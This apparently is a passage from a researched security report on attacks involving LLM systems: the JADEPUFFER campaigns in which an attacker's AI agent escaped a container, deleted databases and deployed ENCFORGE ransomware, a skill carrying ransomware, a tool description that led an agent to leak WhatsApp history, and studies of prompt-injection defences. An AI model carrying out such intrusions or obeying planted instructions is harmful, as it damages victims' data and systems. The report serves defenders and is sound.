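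The Bitcoin address in the ransom note may belong to the operator, or the model may have recalled it from its training data, in which case any payment would go to someone unconnected with the attack. The address is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so it would have appeared often in an LLM's training data. It is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. Clark says Sysdig can't tell from its data which explanation is right.

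The evidence suggests that an LLM agent very likely carried out long stretches of the attack, but it doesn't show which model the agent used. CyberScoop reports evidence of several models and mentions keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini, but Sysdig lists those keys among the secrets the agent was looking for.

### How much a person did

After the first headlines, Clark clarified to CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation, provided the servers behind it and chosen the victim. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* adds that the person had also found the initial credentials. Sysdig's phrase "end-to-end" therefore covers the work between the break-in and the ransom note, but not choosing the target or, apparently, finding the most important password.

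*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who complained that coverage had lost sight of the human behind the agent. Walton thought this person looked like an amateur because they let the agent encrypt a system without keeping the key and didn't supply their own Bitcoin address. The point about the key is convincing, but the one about the address assumes an answer to a question about the wallet that Sysdig left open.

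The Decoder's *Jadepuffer is the first agentic ransomware operation* noted that neither the victim, the police nor another security company had confirmed the case, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. It also cited Shane Barney, the chief information security officer of Keeper Security, who called the attack a failure of credential management at machine speed. Barney has a commercial interest too, since Keeper sells password management, but his description fits because the agent opened MinIO with a default password and MySQL with one that somebody had already obtained.

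Extortion against exposed databases also predates LLM agents. Clark compares the ransom note with those of earlier MySQL campaigns, whose operators reused the same contact addresses across thousands of victims. A simple script with the root password could have deleted this database. The agent was more useful against Nacos, where it had to choose between several methods and recover from errors.

### Signs that the Langflow server was bait

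Clark calls the Langflow server a compromised instance and never says that Sysdig ran it as a honeypot, but several details suggest that it did. Clark writes that the stolen MinIO credentials went into a file "inside the jail", meaning a closed environment for watching an intruder, and that Sysdig logged them as a captured artifact. As in the marimo case of 29 May, the planted text also makes little sense on an ordinary company's server.

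Sysdig also had the means to run a honeypot. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the company set up honeypots in March 2026 to watch attackers exploit a different Langflow flaw. In July, after Sysdig published its first account, JADEPUFFER returned to the same server and got in through the same flaw as before, which a company that had just learned of a ransomware attack would normally have fixed.

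If the server was bait, the MinIO store and the credentials in it were probably decoys too. As with the marimo server, the intrusion would then reveal little about what real companies keep within an attacker's reach.

It is harder to tell whether the database server was real or a decoy. Clark describes it as a production system and says the databases the agent deleted included customer data. Sysdig knows about the server from material captured on the Langflow server and hasn't named the victim. If the Langflow server was a honeypot and the database was real, the attacker used a researchers' decoy to damage someone else's business.

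### The second campaign and ENCFORGE

On 20 July Sysdig described JADEPUFFER's return. According to *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), the attacker this time had a purpose-built ransomware program called ENCFORGE, which avoided the first campaign's mistake with the key.

ENCFORGE encrypts files with a key it creates for each run, then encrypts that file key with a public key built into the program. Only someone with the matching private key can decrypt the file key, so the operator can leave it in encrypted form on the victim's machine and still sell the means to recover the files. Before encrypting files, the program stops any software that has them open. It encrypts only parts of each file, which is faster. It has no network functions, so it can't send data out, and Clark found no sign of data theft elsewhere in this session.

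ENCFORGE targets about 180 file types, including trained models, training checkpoints, datasets and the indexes that AI applications use for search. Clark argues that its author designed it for AI infrastructure, partly because its help text suggests further AI formats that a user could add. The AI targeting does look deliberate, but ENCFORGE looks more like a general ransomware program with unusually good coverage of AI files. Clark names only 22 AI and data formats, about an eighth of the total, and the other types include Apple office documents and software projects. The code also contains instructions for closing Word and Outlook on Windows. The coverage of AI files still matters because a company without a backup would have to retrain a lost model.

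The attacker first searched the Langflow server for credentials and tried them on internal databases. The agent then found a Docker socket, which gives control of the host, and tried to download ENCFORGE into the container, but the download failed. Over about five and a half minutes, the agent wrote a series of scripts to escape the container through the socket, each correcting or extending the one before. The last script was supposed to copy ENCFORGE onto the host, run a trial scan, start the encryption, and count the encrypted files.

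Clark says the agent found a working escape to the host but doesn't say how many files were encrypted, and it isn't clear that ENCFORGE ever ran. The final script was meant to copy ENCFORGE from the folder where the failed download would have saved it. The address the agent had used returns an error, and Sysdig's researchers obtained ENCFORGE from a slightly different address on the same server. Unless the agent got the file another way, it had nothing to run once it reached the host. If Sysdig had built the attacked server as a decoy, the Docker service may also have been simulated.

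The evidence linking the two campaigns is fairly strong. Clark relies mainly on the email address that appears in both ransom notes. That address was public by the second attack, so an imitator could have copied it, but would have gained little by sending victims to another criminal's mailbox. Both attacks also came from the same IP address and targeted the same Langflow server, which Sysdig hadn't publicly identified.

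Both campaigns began with a flaw in Langflow that let the attacker run code directly, not with a prompt injection or a leaked prompt. The only planted text in Sysdig's two accounts was aimed at the attacker's own agent.

### Ransomware carried by an agent skill

In December 2025, the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack in which the victim's own agent takes part. The company's researchers took an openly available Anthropic skill for making animated images and added a function that looked like a routine helper. When Claude used the skill, the function downloaded and ran another program. In the test, that program was MedusaLocker, an existing family of ransomware, which encrypted the test machine's files.

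After the user approved the skill once, the helper could fetch and start the ransomware without further approval. The harmful step was in the skill's code and Claude was using the skill for its stated purpose, so the attack didn't depend on getting the model to ignore its instructions.

Cato's demonstration therefore shows every step from a plugin to encrypted files, which JADEPUFFER's first campaign doesn't. But it ran on a machine the researchers had prepared, and the ransomware didn't have to steal a credential or reach a second system. A real attacker would also have to get someone to install the skill, though the thousands of downloads of malicious skills from ClawdHub suggest that this is the easier part.

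If Sysdig is right that the database was genuine, JADEPUFFER was a real attacker who destroyed data on a second server. A password stolen through an LLM plugin did not lead to ransomware on another machine in either case.

### AI as the operator and AI as the way in

News coverage of "AI ransomware" often mixes up two kinds of attack. In one, an AI agent does work that a person would otherwise do at a keyboard. In the other, the attacker gets in through the victim's LLM software. JADEPUFFER's campaigns had both features, but neither required the other. A person with a conventional script could have exploited the same Langflow flaw, and the agent could have started from any other server that ran untrusted code.

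Other cases had an LLM entry point or an AI operator, but not both. Cato's altered skill let ordinary ransomware in through an LLM agent, but no AI directed the attack. In the marimo intrusion of 10 May, an AI agent probably ran the attack, but the entry point was a Python notebook.

Ransomware gangs have begun to use AI operators too. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack by the 3AM gang as a hybrid operation, in which a person did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. Baciu's employer, the security company Bitdefender, published the analysis on 3 November 2026 and had not investigated such a case before. The gang Aur0ra also uses AI agents as operators. These cases are evidence about attackers' methods, but they don't show that plugins are dangerous, because an organisation that has never installed an LLM application can still face an attacker who uses one.

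An AI operator may leave defenders less time. Roey Eliyahu, the chief executive of Salt Security, told ITPro that the gap between the first warning and serious damage is now seconds, not hours. JADEPUFFER's quick corrections partly support this, since each failed step gave defenders very little time. But the operation as a whole was slower. The agent spent about eight minutes just searching for a way out of the database container, before it encrypted anything.

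Clark also argues that an attacker now needs little more than the money to run an agent. The first campaign supports this claim for destruction but not for extortion, because the operator had no reliable way to decrypt the files and possibly no way to collect the payment. With ENCFORGE, the operator could decrypt the files if they kept the private key, and the ransom note gives a contact for payment instructions instead of a Bitcoin address. When Clark spoke to CyberScoop about the first campaign, Sysdig had not seen JADEPUFFER attack any other victims.

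## How often these attacks happen and what they cost

JADEPUFFER is only one operation, so it can't show how common such attacks are. The largest attempt to count them is part of the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) says draws on thousands of real-world security incidents. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

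Those databases mainly record software flaws, often found by researchers who never attacked anyone, so the total is not a count of break-ins. It also can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many LLM applications are in use.

### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

Practitioners voted prompt injection the most serious risk, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if ranked on incident data alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation, which it calls a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the risk.

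The explanation is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if few attackers tried prompt injection, or if victims rarely noticed or reported it. To tell these explanations apart, OWASP would need to know how many attempts failed, and vulnerability databases don't record that.

Tests give mixed support to the explanation that prevention efforts keep the numbers down. Two of the seven models in the TicketOracle experiment resisted every injection, but the AGENTS.md file from the Downloads folder worked on Codex in more than 90% of attempts. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet practitioners ranked that risk second, and the incident data supports their ranking. If effort alone were enough, there should be few recorded leaks too. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because sensitive information often leaks by accident,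 without an attacker.

These attacks are probably under-reported. When an agent obeys a planted instruction, there may be no product flaw for a CVE to describe. After its AGENTS.md research, Forever Security concluded that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had anything to patch, so that attack might never have entered a vulnerability database. Victims can also miss the attack completely, as the user would have in Lupinacci and colleagues' poisoned-document tests.

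A third possibility is that the records exist but don't show that an LLM was involved. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines GitHub's security advisories, public notices about flaws in open-source packages. An advisory has fields for the package, the severity and the type of coding mistake, but none for whether an LLM was involved. One advisory is for a flaw in spacy-llm, a language-processing library, that let attackers run code through a prompt template. GitHub correctly labelled it code injection, but anyone searching by label would not learn that the flaw involved prompts.

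The researchers read 100 advisories in full and judged that 18 involved prompt injection, making it the third most common of OWASP's ten categories in their sample. They allowed several categories per advisory, and at least 13 of the 18 also counted as excessive agency or improper output handling. If OWASP recorded only one category for each incident, it could easily have filed most cases like these under another category. Invicti doesn't say in its account which method OWASP used.

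The databases can't be the whole explanation either. Misinformation ranked near the top of OWASP's incident data, while Shifat and colleagues found no case of it in their 100 advisories. A collection broad enough to include a model's false statements should also be able to include prompt injection.

The low count of attacks is probably due at least as much to under-reporting and labelling as to good defences. All three explanations imply that prompt injection is more dangerous than the count suggests, but only the last would mean that current defences are working.

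### Two studies of published flaws

Shifat and colleagues started with 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related terms. They sorted the 133 affected packages by hand and found that 33 had no real connection with LLMs. They then closely read a random sample of 100 of the remaining advisories.

| OWASP category (2025 edition) | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 |
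| Excessive Agency | 20 |
| Prompt Injection | 18 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 17 |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

*The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories belong to several categories.*

The most common coding weaknesses across all 295 advisories were code injection (24), unsafe deserialisation (22) and two forms of command injection (22 and 19). The researchers found no evidence of a new kind of coding weakness specific to LLMs. This result partly reflects the method, because advisory writers have to choose from an existing catalogue of weaknesses. The catalogue includes prompt injection (MITRE's CWE-1427), which wasn't among the ten most common.

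About two thirds of the flaws were rated high or critical, and about a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, reached a similar conclusion from a larger set of 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects. They classed 431 (81.5%) as traditional and the other 98 (18.5%) as specific to LLM systems. The largest traditional groups were path traversal (121), injection flaws (91) and faulty access control (76).

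That second group includes 28 cases of unsafe deserialisation while loading a model file, which an attacker could exploit without the model running. Only 24 cases, or 4.5% of the total, involved a flaw in how software handled the model's output. Eleven of these led to code or command injection and five to SQL injection. Because Ma, Rong and colleagues studied flaws that need a model, the 4.5% is the better figure to compare with their work.

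The result also reflects what bounty hunters look for, since two thirds of the 529 vulnerabilities came from huntr, a bug bounty platform. Only four were in plugin or tool-calling frameworks, and the sample included just three such projects. The share of flaws involving the model may have risen since then, as more applications give models tools. Shifat and colleagues' 18% is consistent with a rise, but they defined the category differently, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

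### Flaws that attackers have used

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is a better record of real attacks, because CISA adds a flaw only when it has reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. Langflow has the clearest record there of any LLM framework, with six flaws listed by the end of October 2026. The Hacker News gives dates for three of them.

| Flaw | What it allowed | Fixed in version | Added to the catalogue |
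|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Running code without an account | 1.3.0 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Running code without an account | 1.9.0 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Bypassing the checks that separate one user from another | 1.9.1 | 7 July 2026 |

None of the three needs a model's cooperation.

CISA added CVE-2025-3248 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities five weeks after Langflow released a fix. The first attack came no later than that and may have come much sooner. The catalogue doesn't record the date of the first attack or the number of victims.

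Attackers can also keep using a flaw long after a fix is available, as JADEPUFFER did, because many operators don't upgrade. Wang and colleagues checked 63,243 LLM services reachable from the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three popular products accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services: Ollama, which runs models on a user's own hardware; Open WebUI, a chat interface; and Dify, which people use to build LLM applications.

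The researchers inferred most of this from the version numbers that the services displayed. An old version number is good evidence that a flaw is present, but it doesn't show that anyone has attacked the service or that it held anything worth stealing.

### What a full compromise can do

Security professionals sort damage into three kinds: loss of confidentiality, when someone reads data they shouldn't; loss of integrity, when someone changes data or software; and loss of availability, when the owner can no longer use the data or software. An intruder with full control of an LLM system can cause all three.

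The intrusions at LiteLLM and through marimo mainly threatened confidentiality, because the attackers wanted keys and passwords. A company can't undo the theft of a chat history or a model it has trained the way it can cancel a stolen key. The chat history may reveal more than the model, because staff in every department ask the same assistant questions.

Damage to integrity can continue after the attacker has lost access. Suppose an attacker gets into the server behind a company's purchasing assistant and adds a sentence to the system prompt stating that a certain supplier has passed every check. Even after the company discovers the break-in, fixes the flaw and replaces its keys, the assistant goes on recommending the supplier because the sentence is still in the prompt. Restoring a backup removes the sentence only if the backup was made before the change.

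Software flaws have made it possible to change another organisation's prompts. CodeWall could have rewritten the prompts in McKinsey's Lilli, and Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in Lunary, a platform for monitoring LLM applications, that let users at one organisation create, edit or delete another's prompts.

An attacker can achieve something similar without changing the system prompt. Many assistants keep a long-term memory or search company documents, and Invicti notes that an injection stored in either place affects every later conversation that draws on it. If the assistant can also use tools, it may make a wrong payment or a wrong change to a program as well as give a wrong answer.

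Tampering with the model itself is harder to detect than tampering with a prompt. An administrator can read a prompt, but a model's weights are millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can find a malicious change by reading them. The owner can check the weights file by comparing its hash with that of a trusted copy, provided the copy or its hash was stored where the intruder couldn't reach it.

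The published accounts of the marimo, LiteLLM and JADEPUFFER intrusions don't report altered prompts or models. Most attackers so far may have preferred something they could sell or hold to ransom, or victims may not have noticed such changes. Wang and colleagues associate 35.5% of the flaws in their impact analysis with model tampering, 21.1% with unauthorised use of graphics processors and 18.1% with exposure of sensitive datasets. These are things an attacker could do with the flaws, not recorded damage.

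Ransomware is the obvious threat to availability, but attackers can also exhaust a company's budget or computing capacity. According to Invicti, OWASP warns in its 2026 edition that attackers can use stolen credentials or specially written prompts to trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. One request to a reasoning model with several tools can cost far more than an ordinary chat message, so limiting the number of requests may not prevent a large bill.

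### The cost of rebuilding an encrypted model

Sysdig's researchers estimate that rebuilding a production model encrypted by ransomware would cost a company between $75,000 and $500,000 in rented graphics processors and engineers' time, The Hacker News reports. Companies often keep several specialised versions of a model on shared storage, so one run of the ENCFORGE ransomware could encrypt them all. Rebuilding four such models would cost $300,000 to $2 million by that estimate. If the training data was on the same machine, the company would have to reconstruct it before rebuilding the models.

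Sysdig sells products that detect this kind of attack, so it benefits if companies expect the damage to be expensive. The Hacker News gives the estimate without a breakdown, and no company has publicly confirmed paying such a sum after ENCFORGE.

The range is believable for a company that has adapted an existing model to its own data and has no backup. A company that runs an openly available model unchanged, however, can download it again for almost nothing, and one that uses a commercial model over the internet has no weights to lose. A developer that trained a large model from scratch could lose far more than $500,000. Anyone with a recent copy that the attacker can't reach mainly loses the time it takes to restore the system.

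### The Binance theft

In the most expensive known intrusion involving a company's own AI tool, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

Binance published an initial report on 3 November. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the sequence of events. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) adds details of the first two steps.

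| Date | What happened | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | An employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software | The employee had been trying to install an AI coding tool |
| September | A fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download an interview assignment containing malicious code | No confirmed part |
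| 20 October | The attacker used that engineer's computer to gain control of two wallet developers' computers | The attacker used an internal Binance AI tool |
| 29 October | The attacker ran a malicious script from one wallet developer's computer, with credentials stolen from the other | No confirmed part |

Binance noticed the June infection, replaced the device and changed the credentials. By then the attacker had learned who worked on the wallets. The Security Alliance estimates that the attacker was inside the company from the September interview, about eight weeks before the theft (EconoTimes, *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach*, 2026).

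In September, the attacker posed as a project director on a real job-hunting platform, arranged interviews with a supposed HR representative and chief executive, and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos. The code in the assignment ran as soon as the engineer began installing it, and replaced a development tool with a malicious version that took commands from the attacker.

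The June victim wanted an AI coding tool, but the malware was in a copy of Homebrew, and an advertisement for any popular developer tool could have led to the same infection. It is therefore a stretch for Landymore's headline to blame "vibe coding", the practice of having an AI write software from loose instructions. Landymore also wonders whether the attackers made the photos and videos with AI, but acknowledges that the answer isn't clear from Binance's report.

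The AI tool used on 20 October is more relevant to plugins, but little about it is public. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the attacker used it "as part of reaching two more engineers' computers" (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Neither Segal nor The Straits Times explains what the tool could do, whose permissions it had, or whether the attacker injected a prompt, stole a login or used the tool as the engineer would.

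Those details would determine how much the tool contributed. If it could run commands on other developers' machines, it was the means of lateral movement, and this would be by far the most damaging case of an attacker using a company's own agent against it. If it only searched internal documents, it saved some time for an attacker who already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the wallet developers without it.

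Segal lists five steps that needed no AI: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. This list is easier to check against Binance's account. The last item fits the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, in which Binance says the attacker used an engineer's laptop to get into a service container and submit unauthorised withdrawals. Binance found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attacker apparently did not need to steal them, because the compromised systems could already submit withdrawals. Segal's company sells software for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, so it has an interest in emphasising the fake interview, but no obvious interest in playing down the AI tool.

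In the first four minutes, the attacker moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets, then began taking other cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin. Binance suspended withdrawals, but that alone didn't stop the transfers, and its staff had to devise new procedures to revoke the attacker's authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

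Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, leaving roughly $3.45 billion unfrozen. *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* (Huamani, 2026) reported that more than $2.3 billion of the freezes came from Tether and Circle, two companies that issue digital currencies tied to the dollar and can block them. Binance promised to cover all customers' losses, and its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool to Steal $6.3* (2026). Binance had said it would use its own money and its emergency fund, so the 98% figure doesn't show how much was recovered from the hackers.

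Segal also pointed out that companies may learn of such attacks late, because an employee who ran a suspicious file during a job interview can't report it without admitting to looking for another job, possibly on a company laptop. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance, but suggested that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

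## Which defences break the chain

The marimo attack of 10 May would have stopped if any one credential in its chain had been missing. A company therefore needs at least one defence that an attacker can't get past by trying again, but it doesn't need every defence to be perfect.

### Patches, logins and strict inputs

Installing updates is the simplest defence against known flaws. JADEPUFFER broke into Langflow through a flaw that the developers had fixed 15 months earlier. Updates take some testing and downtime, and they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported or stop a prompt injection that needs no flaw. An update can also carry malware, as LiteLLM's did twice in 2026. The malicious versions were available for less than two hours each time, so a company that installs security fixes immediately but waits a day before installing routine releases would have avoided both.

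A login keeps strangers off a plugin server if the server checks permissions on every request. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide from a maker of security-testing software, warns that a server might hide a tool from some users but still run it for anyone who calls it by name. Even with permission checks, a login won't stop a hostile request from a legitimate user's hijacked agent.

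A tool can limit what a hijacked agent does by accepting only typed values, such as a number, a date or an identifier from a fixed list. The calculator that parses arithmetic is safe for this reason, whatever the model writes. This restriction makes tools less flexible, and a tool that runs shell commands can't work this way. Valid values can also do harm. For example, a payment tool will accept an attacker's account number if the account exists.

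### Why a filter that stops 99% of injections is not enough

When a tool has to accept free text, developers often add a filter that checks the model's input for injections or its output for dangerous actions. Filters are easy to add to an existing product, but they slow each request slightly and sometimes block harmless text.

Suppose 1% of injections get past the filter and the model. Half of those run a command, and 40% of those commands find a useful credential. The probability that one attempt succeeds is

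0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002

or 0.2%. The probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

A filter ten times better would lower this to 18%, but the attacker could get back to 86% by making 10,000 attempts. If the company removes the credential, the 40% becomes zero and this route fails however often the attacker tries. Other routes may remain. For example, an attacker who can run commands could still delete files.

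A thousand attempts is realistic. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report from the security company Check Point, which flagged almost 1% of the prompts it observed as indirect injections. At that rate, a company whose agents handle 100,000 prompts would face almost 1,000 injections, although some of the flagged prompts may be false alarms.

The 86% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, and real attempts rarely are. If all 1,000 target the same machine, the credential is either there or not, so the probability of success can't exceed 40%. Attacks that fail once also tend to fail again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of an older model in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, 100 tries would have produced at least one success about 99% of the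 time. The measured figure was 63%, which is still far above 4.7%. An attacker who learns from each failure could also succeed more often than one whose attempts are independent.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

Many early tests of filters used a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human and automated attackers adapted to each defence and broke 12 well-known defences fully or substantially. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) say in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that adapting the attacks raised success rates from nearly zero to over 90%.

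*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups by an LLM that adjusted its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets it was guarding. The only defence that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, was a check in the application's own code that examined each reply before the user saw it. The developers knew which secrets they were protecting, which probably made this check easier to build than a general filter for harmful commands, since nobody can list all of those in advance.

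An attacker can also practise where the defender can't see. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red first tried its attacks on a simulation, then used them on the real agent. It cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at that price, and cancelled another customer's order. Limiting failed attempts on the real agent would not have stopped the practice runs.

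### Better-trained models or designs for a fooled model

Some developers expect training to solve most of the problem. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. GPT-Red had found a successful attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, while human attackers had found one in 13%. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

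Results from independent attacks are less even. Gray Swan runs public prompt injection contests. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Gray Swan then tests newer models with the most widely effective attacks from its contests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from an earlier version of that test, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, gives newer results. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an adaptive automated attacker.

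| Test | Model | Success in one attempt | Success in repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, earlier version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 |
| Gray Swan, earlier version | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| Gray Swan, updated | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 |
| Gray Swan, updated | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% in 15 |
| Gray Swan, updated | Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% in 15 |
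| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 13% in 150, 34% in 320 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost always resisted attacks from the attacker used in its training, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against it in a fifth of cases. The two tests used different kinds of injection and are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to rely on a developer's own attacker. Opus 5's failure rate more than doubled when nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the test. Robustness also depends on what the agent is doing. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.3% of coding scenarios and 4.1% of scenarios where it operated a graphical interface.

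Kurakin and colleagues report the most worrying figures for anyone who relies on training alone. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in 150 tries when the attacker was a weaker Gemini model, but not when it was Argon itself. At the full 320 tries, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted only 10% of scenarios, and three leading open-weight models resisted 1% each. The team used 100 simulated tasks with harmless attacker goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking, and turned off Google's extra filters. The results therefore measure how often a model obeys the wrong instruction, and a deployed product might block more attacks.

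Schneier says preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, although models are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader objected that the paper Schneier cited was about attacks by a model's own users, and that a new kind of model might separate trusted from untrusted text. The objection is fair, but companies have to protect the models they use today. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

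In a June post on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), Willison agreed that training makes attacks much harder, but advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a better attacker will fail. Even if the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would still be consistent with a true success rate of about one in 2,000.

The two sides overlap in practice because the developers with the best results don't rely on training alone. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that training has made failures less likely, but the potential damage has grown as agents gain more access. OWASP quotes Steve Wilson, the founder of its LLM list, who recommends assuming that an AI will sometimes be fooled and enforcing limits on what it can reach. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for an assistant that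 only drafts text, but not for an agent that can move money or delete a database.

### CaMeL and its cost

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a design that protects an agent even if an injection fools one of its models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the job applicants in a database and send the summary to Julie on Slack.

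1. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no applicant data. It writes a short program that queries the database, has the results summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the records without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the records and writes the summary.
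4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data came from and whether the owner's policies allow it to go to that recipient.

If an applicant's record contains an instruction to email everything to an outsider, the second model may try to follow it, but it can't send anything because the program has no email step and text in a record can't add one. The attacker could still corrupt the summary or influence which of the program's existing branches runs.

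Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in multi-agent systems, with five models and 949 attacked tasks per model. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because GPT-5.5 already resisted every attack without it and Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. The attacks were not adaptive, so CaMeL might have helped the stronger models more in a harder test.

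The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent passed untrusted data to another as part of its instructions. The second agent's planning model then treated the attacker's text as a trusted request. Sending instructions and data between agents separately reduced the success rate to zero.

CaMeL makes agents less useful because the planning model must write its program before it sees any data. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better models may make the design more practical. The separate channel between agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average.

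*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with two systems that check the agent's tool calls during the run and let it choose its next step after seeing each result.

| System | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 (0.6%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |
| Progent | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |

SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt the other two systems to their test, which may have made CaMeL look less useful than it is. Still, both studies found that systems with strong protection complete much less work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines the broader family of designs that track data and restrict where it can go, and concludes that a better arrangement of agents and tools can recover only some of the lost usefulness.

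### Gateways and human approval

A company can also put a gateway between its agent and the agent's tools without changing the agent. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, built one with two rules. The agent may send something only to a recipient the user has named or who is in the company's directory. It may take a high-risk action, such as deleting a file, only if the user's request contains a matching word.

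The gateway blocked 523 of 588 attacks (88.9%) that tried to send or change something. It allowed all the necessary tool calls in 91 of 97 ordinary tasks. It stopped nearly every attack in the banking and office tests but only about two thirds in the travel test, where an attacker might ask for a false hotel review. It also missed phishing links sent to real colleagues, because it checked the recipient but not the message. The test used a benchmark's recorded tool calls instead of a live agent, so it doesn't show what an agent would try after a refusal.

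A gateway has to be able to block a call because the main model can ignore a warning, as happened with the older Claude Code in Xie and colleagues' attack.

Human approval can catch actions that fit the rules but make no sense to the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found that policy checks with simulated approval reduced an agent's usefulness by 8.6 percentage points. A simulated approver doesn't get bored or stop reading, so this figure doesn't show how many attacks a real person would catch.

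An approval request can also be misleading. SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration in which a tool that offered a random fact of the day later changed its description. The new description contained instructions to misuse a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker. Approval works best when it is reserved for a few serious actions and the request shows the actual recipient and content.

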